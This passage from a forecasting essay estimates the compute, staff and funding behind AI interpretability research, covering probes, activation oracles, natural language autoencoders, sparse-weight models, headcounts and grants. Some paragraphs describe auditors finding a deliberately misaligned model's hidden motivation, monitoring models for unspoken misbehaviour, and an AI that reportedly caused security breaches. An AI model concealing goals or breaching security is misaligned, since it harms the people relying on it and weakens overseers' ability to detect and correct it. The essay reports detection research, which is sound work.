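
All these estimates assume that researchers will still use dictionaries in 2030. Other methods have very different costs. The cheapest is the linear probe, a classifier for detecting one concept in a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false.

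For example, suppose a team has 100,000 labelled passages of 100 tokens each. Running Gemma 2 9B over them takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or six minutes on one H100 at half of peak speed. Fitting the probe's 3,584 weights adds almost nothing. The total is about 1/40,000 of the estimate for the CLT. Once trained, the probe adds less than a millionth to the compute needed to run the model, so a developer can apply it to every token.

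However, a probe finds only the concept it was trained to find. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe probes as a way to test hypotheses and SAEs as a way to generate them. Testing for a million concepts would require a million sets of labelled examples, and a probe for deception needs examples in which researchers know the model is deceiving someone.

If probes became the main method, a forecaster could almost ignore the compute used for training. Progress would depend on how quickly people or language models could propose concepts and produce reliable examples. Coverage would also be a poor measure of progress, because a collection of probes doesn't show which concepts are missing.

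### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers can also train a language model to explain another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the text that produced them was positive. The training data contained about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training took 10 H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 90 hours on the newer H200 chip for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. By comparison, the small CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for a 1-billion-parameter model took 136 H100-hours.

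The oracles also did well on tasks they hadn't trained on. In one test, an oracle had to identify a secret word from models that other researchers had trained to hint at the word without stating it. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used the models' internals.

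An activation oracle can invent an answer, or it can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain came from better questions and answers, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. They trained every version on 50 million tokens, so a forecast based on training compute would have missed the improvement.

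The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to make them better than linear probes. Asking the same question several times helps. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but it produced an answer in only 19% of cases and took ten times as much compute per question.

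A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question, unlike an oracle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the share of variance explained from 38% to 71%. The 576 chip-hours are about a seventh of the estimate for the CLT on Gemma 2 9B, a model a third of the size, but they exclude an initial round of fine-tuning and cover only one layer.

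Running an NLA takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. It would write 5 million tokens to explain a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. They expect that SAEs or probes might need little enough compute to run on every token during a model's training, but that NLAs need too much. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, an NLA could describe roughly 750 million activations before using as much compute as training the CLT. That is plenty for auditing selected passages but far too few for continuous monitoring.

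NLAs may also save human time, because people can read the output directly. Anthropic used them in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors that had an NLA but no access to the training data found a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. However, NLA outputs also include false claims, and the rate of demonstrably false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so researchers have to confirm important findings with other methods.

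If these models replaced dictionaries, a forecaster would need to estimate how much text labs want explained, rather than how many features they want to find. The explainer is itself a language model, so the method might also improve as language models do, and Bauer and colleagues think it may scale well with capabilities. This would help interpretability keep pace with language models, but nobody has yet shown that explanations of stronger models are more reliable.

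### Networks with sparse weights

Sharkey and colleagues favour exploring models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for researchers to trace.

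Researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The part of a sparse model needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark, had 12 components and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which was not true of dense models.

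These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If that took 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's original training compute, it would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 10 to 100 times what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Training more efficiently than OpenAI did in 2020 would reduce this total. Better optimisation and sparse kernels could reduce the extra compute sparse models need relative to dense ones, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

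Human time also remains a constraint. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they chose those circuits because they looked simple. They also had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

One proposal for frontier models is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and translate between the two models' activations. In early experiments, researchers changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, whose output changed as expected. To save compute, a lab could train the sparse model only on an important type of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Nobody has published how much compute this approach would need at frontier scale. A forecaster who expects sparse networks to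 succeed should therefore make the forecast depend on a large fall in the compute penalty, or restrict it to a few behaviours.

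## How many people work on interpretability

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate. The most detailed comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists 67 active groups doing technical AI safety research and estimates that 604 full-time equivalents worked in them in September 2025. McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 300.

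Each group on the list belongs to one category, and ten of them fall under interpretability.

| Group | Founded | Estimated FTE, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern University | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group, MIT | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
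| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

These groups account for a fifth of the 604. More than half of their staff work at just two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire.

McAleese made the list alone. For each group, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess". People who know the organisations have since disputed some of the guesses. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than 30, and a member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 rather than 10.

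Assigning each group to one category overcounts interpretability researchers at some groups and undercounts them at others. The table counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers, but interpretability is only one of the 13 safety teams that Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists at the company. The table counts none of the 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind or the 15 at OpenAI, though both companies have interpretability teams. The list also includes only a few university groups and misses academics who study the insides of models but don't describe their work as AI safety.

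The total is probably too low. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post shows more than 100 for the same year. If McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, the current figure may be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that a change of method explains part of the revision. Increasing the interpretability total of 122 by 50% to 100% would give about 180 to 240 people.

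### Checking the count

Few labs publish the size of their interpretability teams. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the company's team had 17 people in April 2024 and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team had 18 members two months later. Google DeepMind's team had at least eight people in December 2025, when eight members signed Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of the team's new direction.

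Author lists give a rough estimate of how many people McAleese's table misses. Eight of the first 25 authors listed on the *Open Problems* paper by Sharkey and colleagues worked in one of the ten groups. The other 17 included two at Google DeepMind and six at Apollo Research, which McAleese lists under evaluations. If these authors were typical, the ten groups would employ about a third of interpretability researchers, and the field would have about 380 in total. Apollo's staff are probably overrepresented because they led the paper, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to about 290. A sample of 25 people is too small to give a precise figure, but it suggests that most interpretability researchers work outside the groups that specialise in it.

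Arb Research counted by research agenda instead of by organisation. Its ranges for six interpretability agendas are:

| Agenda | Estimated FTE, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (mostly dictionaries) | 50–100 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Model diffing (comparing versions of a model) | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 |
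| Sum | 200–450 |

The sum counts some people more than once. Leo Gao, for example, appears under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. Shallow Review (2025), the project's website, lists another 30 to 60 FTE each for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", but lists the same ten people under both.

The ranges are also rough. Arb Research's team spent about two hours on each entry and says it isn't specialized in most of the topics, although it asked researchers to check the draft. In a comment on *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), the previous edition, one researcher corrected the range for their agenda from "1-10" to 2.

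Publications are a poor proxy for labour, although they are easier to count than people. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 papers and posts across 14 agendas for 2025, including some that appear twice. Sparse coding has 44, or 0.4 to 0.9 per FTE, while reverse engineering has 33, or 0.2 to 0.3 per FTE. Converting papers into people with the sparse coding ratio would therefore give a much smaller field than using the reverse engineering ratio. A growth rate also can't be calculated from a single year of papers.

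Putting these together, a reasonable range for late 2025 is 150 to 450 FTE.

| Date | Estimated FTE | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 50 | Anthropic's estimate of full-time mechanistic interpretability positions |
| September 2025 | 122 | Staff of the ten groups on McAleese's list |
| September 2025 | 180–240 | The same, raised by 50% to 100% |
| 2025 | 290–380 | The same, scaled up using the author list of *Open Problems* |
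| 2025 | 200–450 | Sum of six agendas from Arb Research |

If a forecaster needs a single number, 250 is a fair choice. It also fits what the podcast host Robert Wiblin said when introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. All these figures are about a year old or more. If the field has kept growing at 26% a year, the range for the end of 2026 would be about 190 to 570.

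### How fast the field is growing

The 26% growth rate comes from McAleese's two totals, since a doubling in three years is 26% a year. McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical safety researchers from 2010 to 2025, which gave 21% a year.

The 21% growth rate is probably too low, because the curve hides all growth within organisations. McAleese drew it by assuming that every organisation had always been its current size, so the data show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010 and Anthropic with 40 in 2021. The doubling from 300 to 600 probably overstates growth, because the 2025 search included more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022.

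Interpretability seems to have grown a little faster than the rest. Under the same assumption of constant size, the ten groups in the first table went from 57 FTE in 2022 to 122 in 2025, which is growth of 29% a year. Nearly half of the 2025 FTE were in groups that started in 2024.

Anthropic counted 50 positions in April 2024 and McAleese counted 122 FTE in September 2025, which would imply much faster growth, about 88% a year. But much of the difference could come from the change in definition, because Anthropic counted only positions focused on mechanistic interpretability, while McAleese counted everyone at the ten groups. A forecaster could start from 25% to 30% a year and add a scenario with faster growth, though nobody has yet measured the same population twice.

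### From headcount to labour

A headcount doesn't show what people work on or whether they have what they need to do it, so it doesn't measure research input on its own.

The largest teams have changed what they work on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating incidents and monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. The number of people building dictionaries could therefore fall even as the field grows. A forecast of coverage should count only the people working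 on coverage, but a forecast of how often interpretability affects an audit can include more of the field.

The counts also combine researchers with engineers. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives an example of why engineers matter. Before training an SAE, the team has to shuffle the stored activations so that the SAE doesn't learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. The team first split the shuffling among many jobs, each of which had to read the entire dataset. As the dataset grew towards 100 terabytes, the shuffling time went from hours to days. The team eliminated the delay by shuffling in several passes, in which each job reads only its own share.

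At the time, Anthropic's 18-person team wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. If researchers and engineers are complements, hiring more researchers without more engineers would have added little. But the two groups are hard to count separately because, according to Anthropic, the team's members often switch between research and engineering.

The shortage of engineers may have eased since 2024, because AI agents now do much of the coding. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also reports that human attention had become the bottleneck, so experienced people may be scarcer than people who can write code.

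### Trainees and supervisors

Plenty of people want to join the field. A spring 2026 review of the evidence on hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical AI safety fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

If a fifth of the fellows work on interpretability, the same as the field's share of McAleese's count, that is 400 to 500 people. A field of 250 people that grows by 26% a year adds only 65 positions, or one for every six to eight of these fellows. About 80% of the pre-2025 alumni of one leading programme went on to work in AI safety, but the number of jobs would have to grow much faster for the 2026 fellows to do as well.

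Fellows also do research during their programmes. If each spends three months on a project, 400 to 500 fellows provide 100 to 125 FTE over a year, about as much as the ten groups in McAleese's table. Fellows usually need guidance, though. For example, a note on a new kind of SAE in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) came from the company's fellows programme and had three authors and a separate editor.

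Few people can provide this guidance. MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in late 2025. It found that a lack of senior researchers was a major bottleneck for technical organisations even when they had money to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

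A small calculation shows how this limits growth. Suppose a field has S senior researchers and J juniors, each senior can supervise k juniors, and juniors produce useful research only when supervised. The effective workforce is then

S + min(J, k·S)

Once there are more juniors than the seniors can supervise, the effective workforce is (1 + k)·S, which grows at the same rate as the number of seniors, however many juniors enter.

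MATS Research doesn't give a value for k, so suppose that 50 of the 250 researchers in the invented field from earlier are senior and that each can supervise four juniors. Each year, 5% of the supervised juniors become senior and 5% of the seniors leave. The number of seniors therefore grows by 4 × 5% − 5% = 15% a year, while a surge of trainees raises the number of juniors by 40% a year.

| Year | Seniors | Juniors | Headcount | Effective workforce |
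|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 58 | 280 | 338 | 288 |
| 2 | 66 | 392 | 458 | 331 |
| 3 | 76 | 549 | 625 | 380 |

After three years the headcount has grown by 150%, but the effective workforce by only 52%. Using headcount as the input would therefore overestimate the available labour by almost two thirds.

The assumption that unsupervised juniors produce nothing is too harsh, since some work well alone and others learn from colleagues. If they were half as productive as supervised ones, the effective workforce would be about 500 in year 3 and would grow by 26% a year instead of 15%. That is still well below the 36% growth in headcount.

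Training juniors faster would raise the limit, but training more of them wouldn't. If 10% of supervised juniors became senior each year instead of 5%, the number of seniors would grow by 35% a year. Organisations could also recruit experienced researchers from other fields, who would need time to learn the subject. Supervision isn't the only constraint. MATS Research found that internal headcount limits prevented some large organisations from growing even when they had the capacity.

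AI tools could worsen the shortage of senior people before they relieve it. According to MATS Research's interviews, senior engineers use coding agents much more effectively than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years.

Anthropic's hiring already fits this pattern. The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of the report by Wilmers and colleagues, says juniors made up 9% of the company's new technical hires, down from 27% a year earlier. These figures cover all technical hires, so the interpretability team's may differ. If labs hire fewer juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to become supervisors.

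### Compared with the people building AI

There is no good count of people working on AI capabilities, but they greatly outnumber interpretability researchers. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. By The Geek's figures, about 61% of its employees were technical around then, or about 1,400 people. McAleese's estimate of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic works out to one for every 35 technical employees.

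This ratio doesn't compare interpretability directly with capabilities research, because many technical employees build products or maintain computer systems. McAleese may also have undercounted Anthropic's safety staff. However, Arb Research too estimated that safety teams were a small share of all staff at five large AI companies, below 5% at every one and below 1% at the lowest.

The capabilities workforce also seems to be growing faster than the safety workforce. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety. The commenter cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and a rough doubling in the number of machine learning papers every two years. These work out to 78% and 41% a year. OpenAI's figure overstates the growth in research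 staff because it includes sales and other business staff, and the number of papers can rise without more researchers if each one publishes more.

If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and interpretability staff by 26%, the number of capabilities workers per interpretability researcher rises by about 40% in five years. If a shortage of supervisors holds the effective growth of interpretability to 15%, as in the invented field, the ratio more than doubles over the same period.

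## Funding, and the compute it buys

If an interpretability researcher costs an employer $250,000 a year, a field of 250 people costs $62.5 million a year. At $1 million each, which is possible at a leading lab if pay includes shares, the total is $250 million. Both per-person costs are assumptions, and neither total includes compute. Public announcements include larger sums, but these mix money already spent with money raised, offered or promised. A forecaster needs figures for annual spending on interpretability, which few funders publish.

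### Venture capital

Goodfire, the company that collected activations from Kimi K2, has raised the largest sums specifically for interpretability. It raised $7 million in August 2024, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, and another $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the second round. The company raised $150 million in a third round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

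The three rounds total $207 million. The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, so it doesn't count as research funding.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The two companies talked several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches, but they reached no deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The purchase money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, so research would have benefited only if OpenAI had then increased its budget.

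None of Goodfire's three announcements includes a yearly budget. If the company spends the $150 million evenly over three years, it will spend $50 million a year, enough for 100 people at $500,000 each, including compute. McAleese estimates that Goodfire had about 29 staff in September 2025. The size of its funding rounds grew 21-fold in 18 months, but this is a poor guide to growth in spending, because a company raises money occasionally and spends it over years.

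Goodfire probably accounts for most of the venture money in the field. Two other interpretability start-ups on McAleese's list, Tilde and Guide Labs, had about nine staff between them.

### Philanthropy and government

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, opened a call for interpretability proposals in 2026. Applicants can request between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. At $250,000 per researcher-year, the smallest grant pays for 1.2 researcher-years and the largest for four. The call doesn't include a total budget. Schmidt Sciences describes the programme as a pilot that may lead to "a significantly larger investment" if the results are promising. A forecaster could include that investment as a scenario but not as committed funding.

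Schmidt Sciences has a separate programme on the science of trustworthy AI that offers grants of up to $5 million. Interpretability is one of many kinds of research eligible for these grants.

The same problem arises on a larger scale with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, for which Davidson wrote the AGI forecast). In early 2025 the grantmaker invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them. Several of the research areas it listed were kinds of interpretability. If interpretability received a fifth of the money, its share of McAleese's headcount, it would get about $8 million.

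The largest philanthropic pledges are even less specific. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Neither pledge commits a stated amount to interpretability. If interpretability received 1% of every $1 billion donated, that would be $10 million, or 40 researcher-years. A forecaster has no data on whether the share will be 1%, 10% or zero, so these pledges belong in an optimistic scenario.

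Governments have mostly paid for interpretability as part of something broader. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for studying the insides of large models. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA, but did not specify a budget. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with £15 million to cover about a dozen subjects, including interpretability. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, funds work on "explainable AI", an older and wider field that includes many methods with little bearing on large language models.

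These amounts are small next to Goodfire's, but it is easier to estimate the research they will fund, because a grant has a start date and a duration, and the funder usually publishes who received it.

### Compute inside the laboratories

Interpretability researchers at an AI company usually receive a share of the compute the company sets aside for research, rather than paying for compute out of a grant. That share is rarely public, but the research budget is easier to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates it for three companies. Denain and Wu took total spending for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings, and for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. They then estimated what it cost to train the models each company had released.

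The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two show the cost of training a CLT for every released model, if each CLT took 1.6% of its model's training compute, as estimated for Gemma 2 9B.

| Company | Research and development compute, one year | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of CLTs at a ratio of 1.6% | CLTs as a share of all R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $7.7 million | 0.15% |
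| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $0.4 million | 0.20% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $0.5 million | 0.36% |

Most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released, so a compute ratio makes dictionaries look more expensive to a lab than they are. A ratio of 10% is enough for all of Gemma Scope's SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, but would be about 1% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

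Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error margins. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money.

A safety team can receive far less compute than it was publicly promised, as the best-known example shows. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Interpretability was only part of the team's work on alignment. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with that work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the compute. OpenAI disbanded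 the team, by then about 25 people, less than a year after setting it up.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the compute in the final year. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year and the team had received 5% of the 2023 amount annually, the team's share of the company's total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept this version of the promise while giving nearly all of its new compute to other work.

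In practice, OpenAI reassessed the team's compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests. They attributed this partly to internal politics, because Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, lost his standing to argue for compute after voting to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

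One percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have cost $50 million, as much as Goodfire's second funding round or at least 50 of Schmidt Sciences' interpretability grants. For a team of 25, that is $2 million per person. Yet the company's Superalignment team reportedly had to give up its more ambitious ideas for lack of compute, which fits the view that work on frontier models needs experiments close to frontier size. A forecaster including lab compute should use a range for interpretability's share, perhaps 0.2% to 2%, and expect it to change from quarter to quarter.

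### Compute outside the laboratories

University researchers rent chips, use their institution's machines or apply for time on someone else's. Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for compute and access to its own GPUs. It also offers help from software engineers, which may be more useful than the chips to a group that has never run a model across several machines.

Size quickly becomes an obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models that Meta has released openly, has 405 billion parameters. Stored at 2 bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold. A group would in practice need two eight-GPU machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, keeping the model loaded for a year would cost

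16 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $280,000

whether or not anyone was running an experiment on it.

NDIF reduces this cost by letting many researchers share one loaded copy. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python, such as setting three neurons in layer 16 to 10 and viewing the output. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations that read or change the model's activations, and sends the graph to NDIF's servers. The servers insert these operations into the model's computation as it runs and return only the results the researcher asked to save. If ten groups split the cost of the Llama copy above equally, each would pay $28,000 a year instead of $280,000.

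Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available by then, so the team suspects that engineering and infrastructure held researchers back. The survey is now old, and small models have improved a great deal, but it shows why funding for the field doesn't automatically lead to research on the most capable models.

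A shared service of this kind can't give researchers access to a closed model's internals unless the developer agrees. Under one such agreement, Goodfire's researchers began working inside OpenAI in November 2026, where they will use Goodfire's tools to monitor and debug training runs. An arrangement like this could add more to the field's knowledge of frontier models than a much larger grant for work on open models, though neither company has publicly put a price on it.

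### What $1 million buys

To convert funding into compute and researchers, a forecaster needs a price for each. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for chips of the H100's generation. At $2, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, enough to pretrain Gemma 2 9B twice if the chips run at half their peak speed. The same sum buys four researcher-years at $250,000 each. At these prices, employing one researcher for a year costs about as much as renting 14 H100s continuously.

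The next table applies the $2 price to several runs from earlier sections. The hours for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 27B are the actual run times. The other hours are estimates for H100s running at half of peak speed.

| Purchase | H100-hours | Cost | Number for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | 136 | $270 | 3,700 |
| CLT for Gemma 2 2B | 210 | $420 | 2,400 |
| Natural language autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 576 | $1,150 | 870 |
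| One set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 9B | 3,400 | $6,800 | 150 |
| CLT for Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $7,700 | 130 |
| Everything in Gemma Scope | 34,000 | $68,000 | 15 |

Half of peak speed is optimistic, since Denain and Wu assume that companies achieve between 15% and 35% when they pretrain models. At those speeds, and across their price range, $1 million buys between 26 and 120 CLTs for Gemma 2 9B. Having a language model label every feature and score every label, at $0.10 per million input tokens, adds about $21,000 per CLT, nearly three times the training cost in the table. At the table's training cost, $1 million then buys about 35 CLTs instead of 130. None of these figures includes storage, failed runs or engineers' pay.

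Suppose a $1 million grant pays for three researcher-years and leaves $250,000 for compute. That is enough to train, label and score eight or nine CLTs for Gemma 2 9B, or about three per researcher-year. Someone who takes two hours to read one attribution graph could easily spend a year on three CLTs. At this scale, doubling the compute budget would add little unless the researchers had a use for many more CLTs.

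The balance changes if the aim is to find rare concepts. Under the earlier assumptions for Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with 10 million live features in every layer cost about $200,000 to train. The cost rises to $20 million with 100 million features per layer and to $2 billion with 1 billion, which is almost ten times the total Goodfire has raised.

### How funders steer the work

Goodfire's venture investors expect a return, so the company has to build something that customers will buy. In 2024 it described tools for debugging and editing models, and in 2025 a platform called Ember that gives customers direct access to a model's features. By 2026 it was selling a "model design environment" for shaping what models learn during training and for scientific discovery. The company reports using interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations, and to find new signs of Alzheimer's disease in a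 model trained on fragments of DNA.

Only part of this work would help a safety team find deception in a frontier model. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that Goodfire's latest round would pay for both the platform and research projects, but the split is not public. If half went to research and half of that concerned language models, a forecast of research on those models would count $37.5 million of the $150 million.

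Selling products could plausibly help interpretability research. Customers notice when a tool fails, which gives the field a test that reconstruction scores don't provide, and revenue could support more researchers than philanthropy would. Goodfire says it continues to invest in basic research, and it has published some of its methods. But customers pay for solutions to their own problems, so a more complete dictionary of a model that already works well enough may have no buyer. A company also has reason to keep its best techniques private.

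Under its agreement with OpenAI, Goodfire gains access to training runs that outsiders almost never see, and will publish some of what it learns. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed the extra help with interpretability.

Philanthropists also influence what researchers work on. Schmidt Sciences wants methods that detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in language models and outperform methods that don't need access to the weights. It excludes work on better training objectives for SAEs unless the researchers also test whether these improve monitoring or steering. The largest lab teams are also moving towards practical safety problems, so total funding, like headcount, could rise while spending on coverage falls.

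### If AI share prices fall

Much of this money depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's founders hold their wealth in Anthropic's shares, so a 50% fall in the price would halve what their shares could fund. Venture investors would pay less for a stake in an interpretability company if its likely customers and buyers were worth less. AI companies would find it harder to raise money for chips, and research teams without a product might lose compute first. A single fall in the market could reduce all these sources, so a forecaster can't assume that one will make up for a loss in another.

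The effect would take time to reach researchers. Goodfire can keep spending what it has already raised, and a philanthropy that has awarded a three-year grant will normally pay it. A fall in share prices in 2026 might therefore reduce hiring most in 2027 or 2028, when companies need to raise more money and existing grants run out. Government budgets depend less on share prices.

A fall could also make chips cheaper to rent, if AI companies needed fewer of them. Take the $1 million budget above, with three quarters for people and one quarter for compute. Suppose the budget shrinks by 30%, salaries stay the same and the price of an H100-hour drops from $2 to $1.20. The group can then afford 30% fewer researcher-years (2.1 instead of 3) but 17% more H100-hours (146,000 instead of 125,000). For work on small open models, where people are already the scarcer input, most of the extra compute would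 be of little use.

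## AI research agents as a new source of labour

People and compute are separate inputs in the headcounts and budgets above. Research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks with little or no human help, make these inputs harder to separate because a lab can now get labour by buying compute. A forecast based only on human headcount omits this labour.

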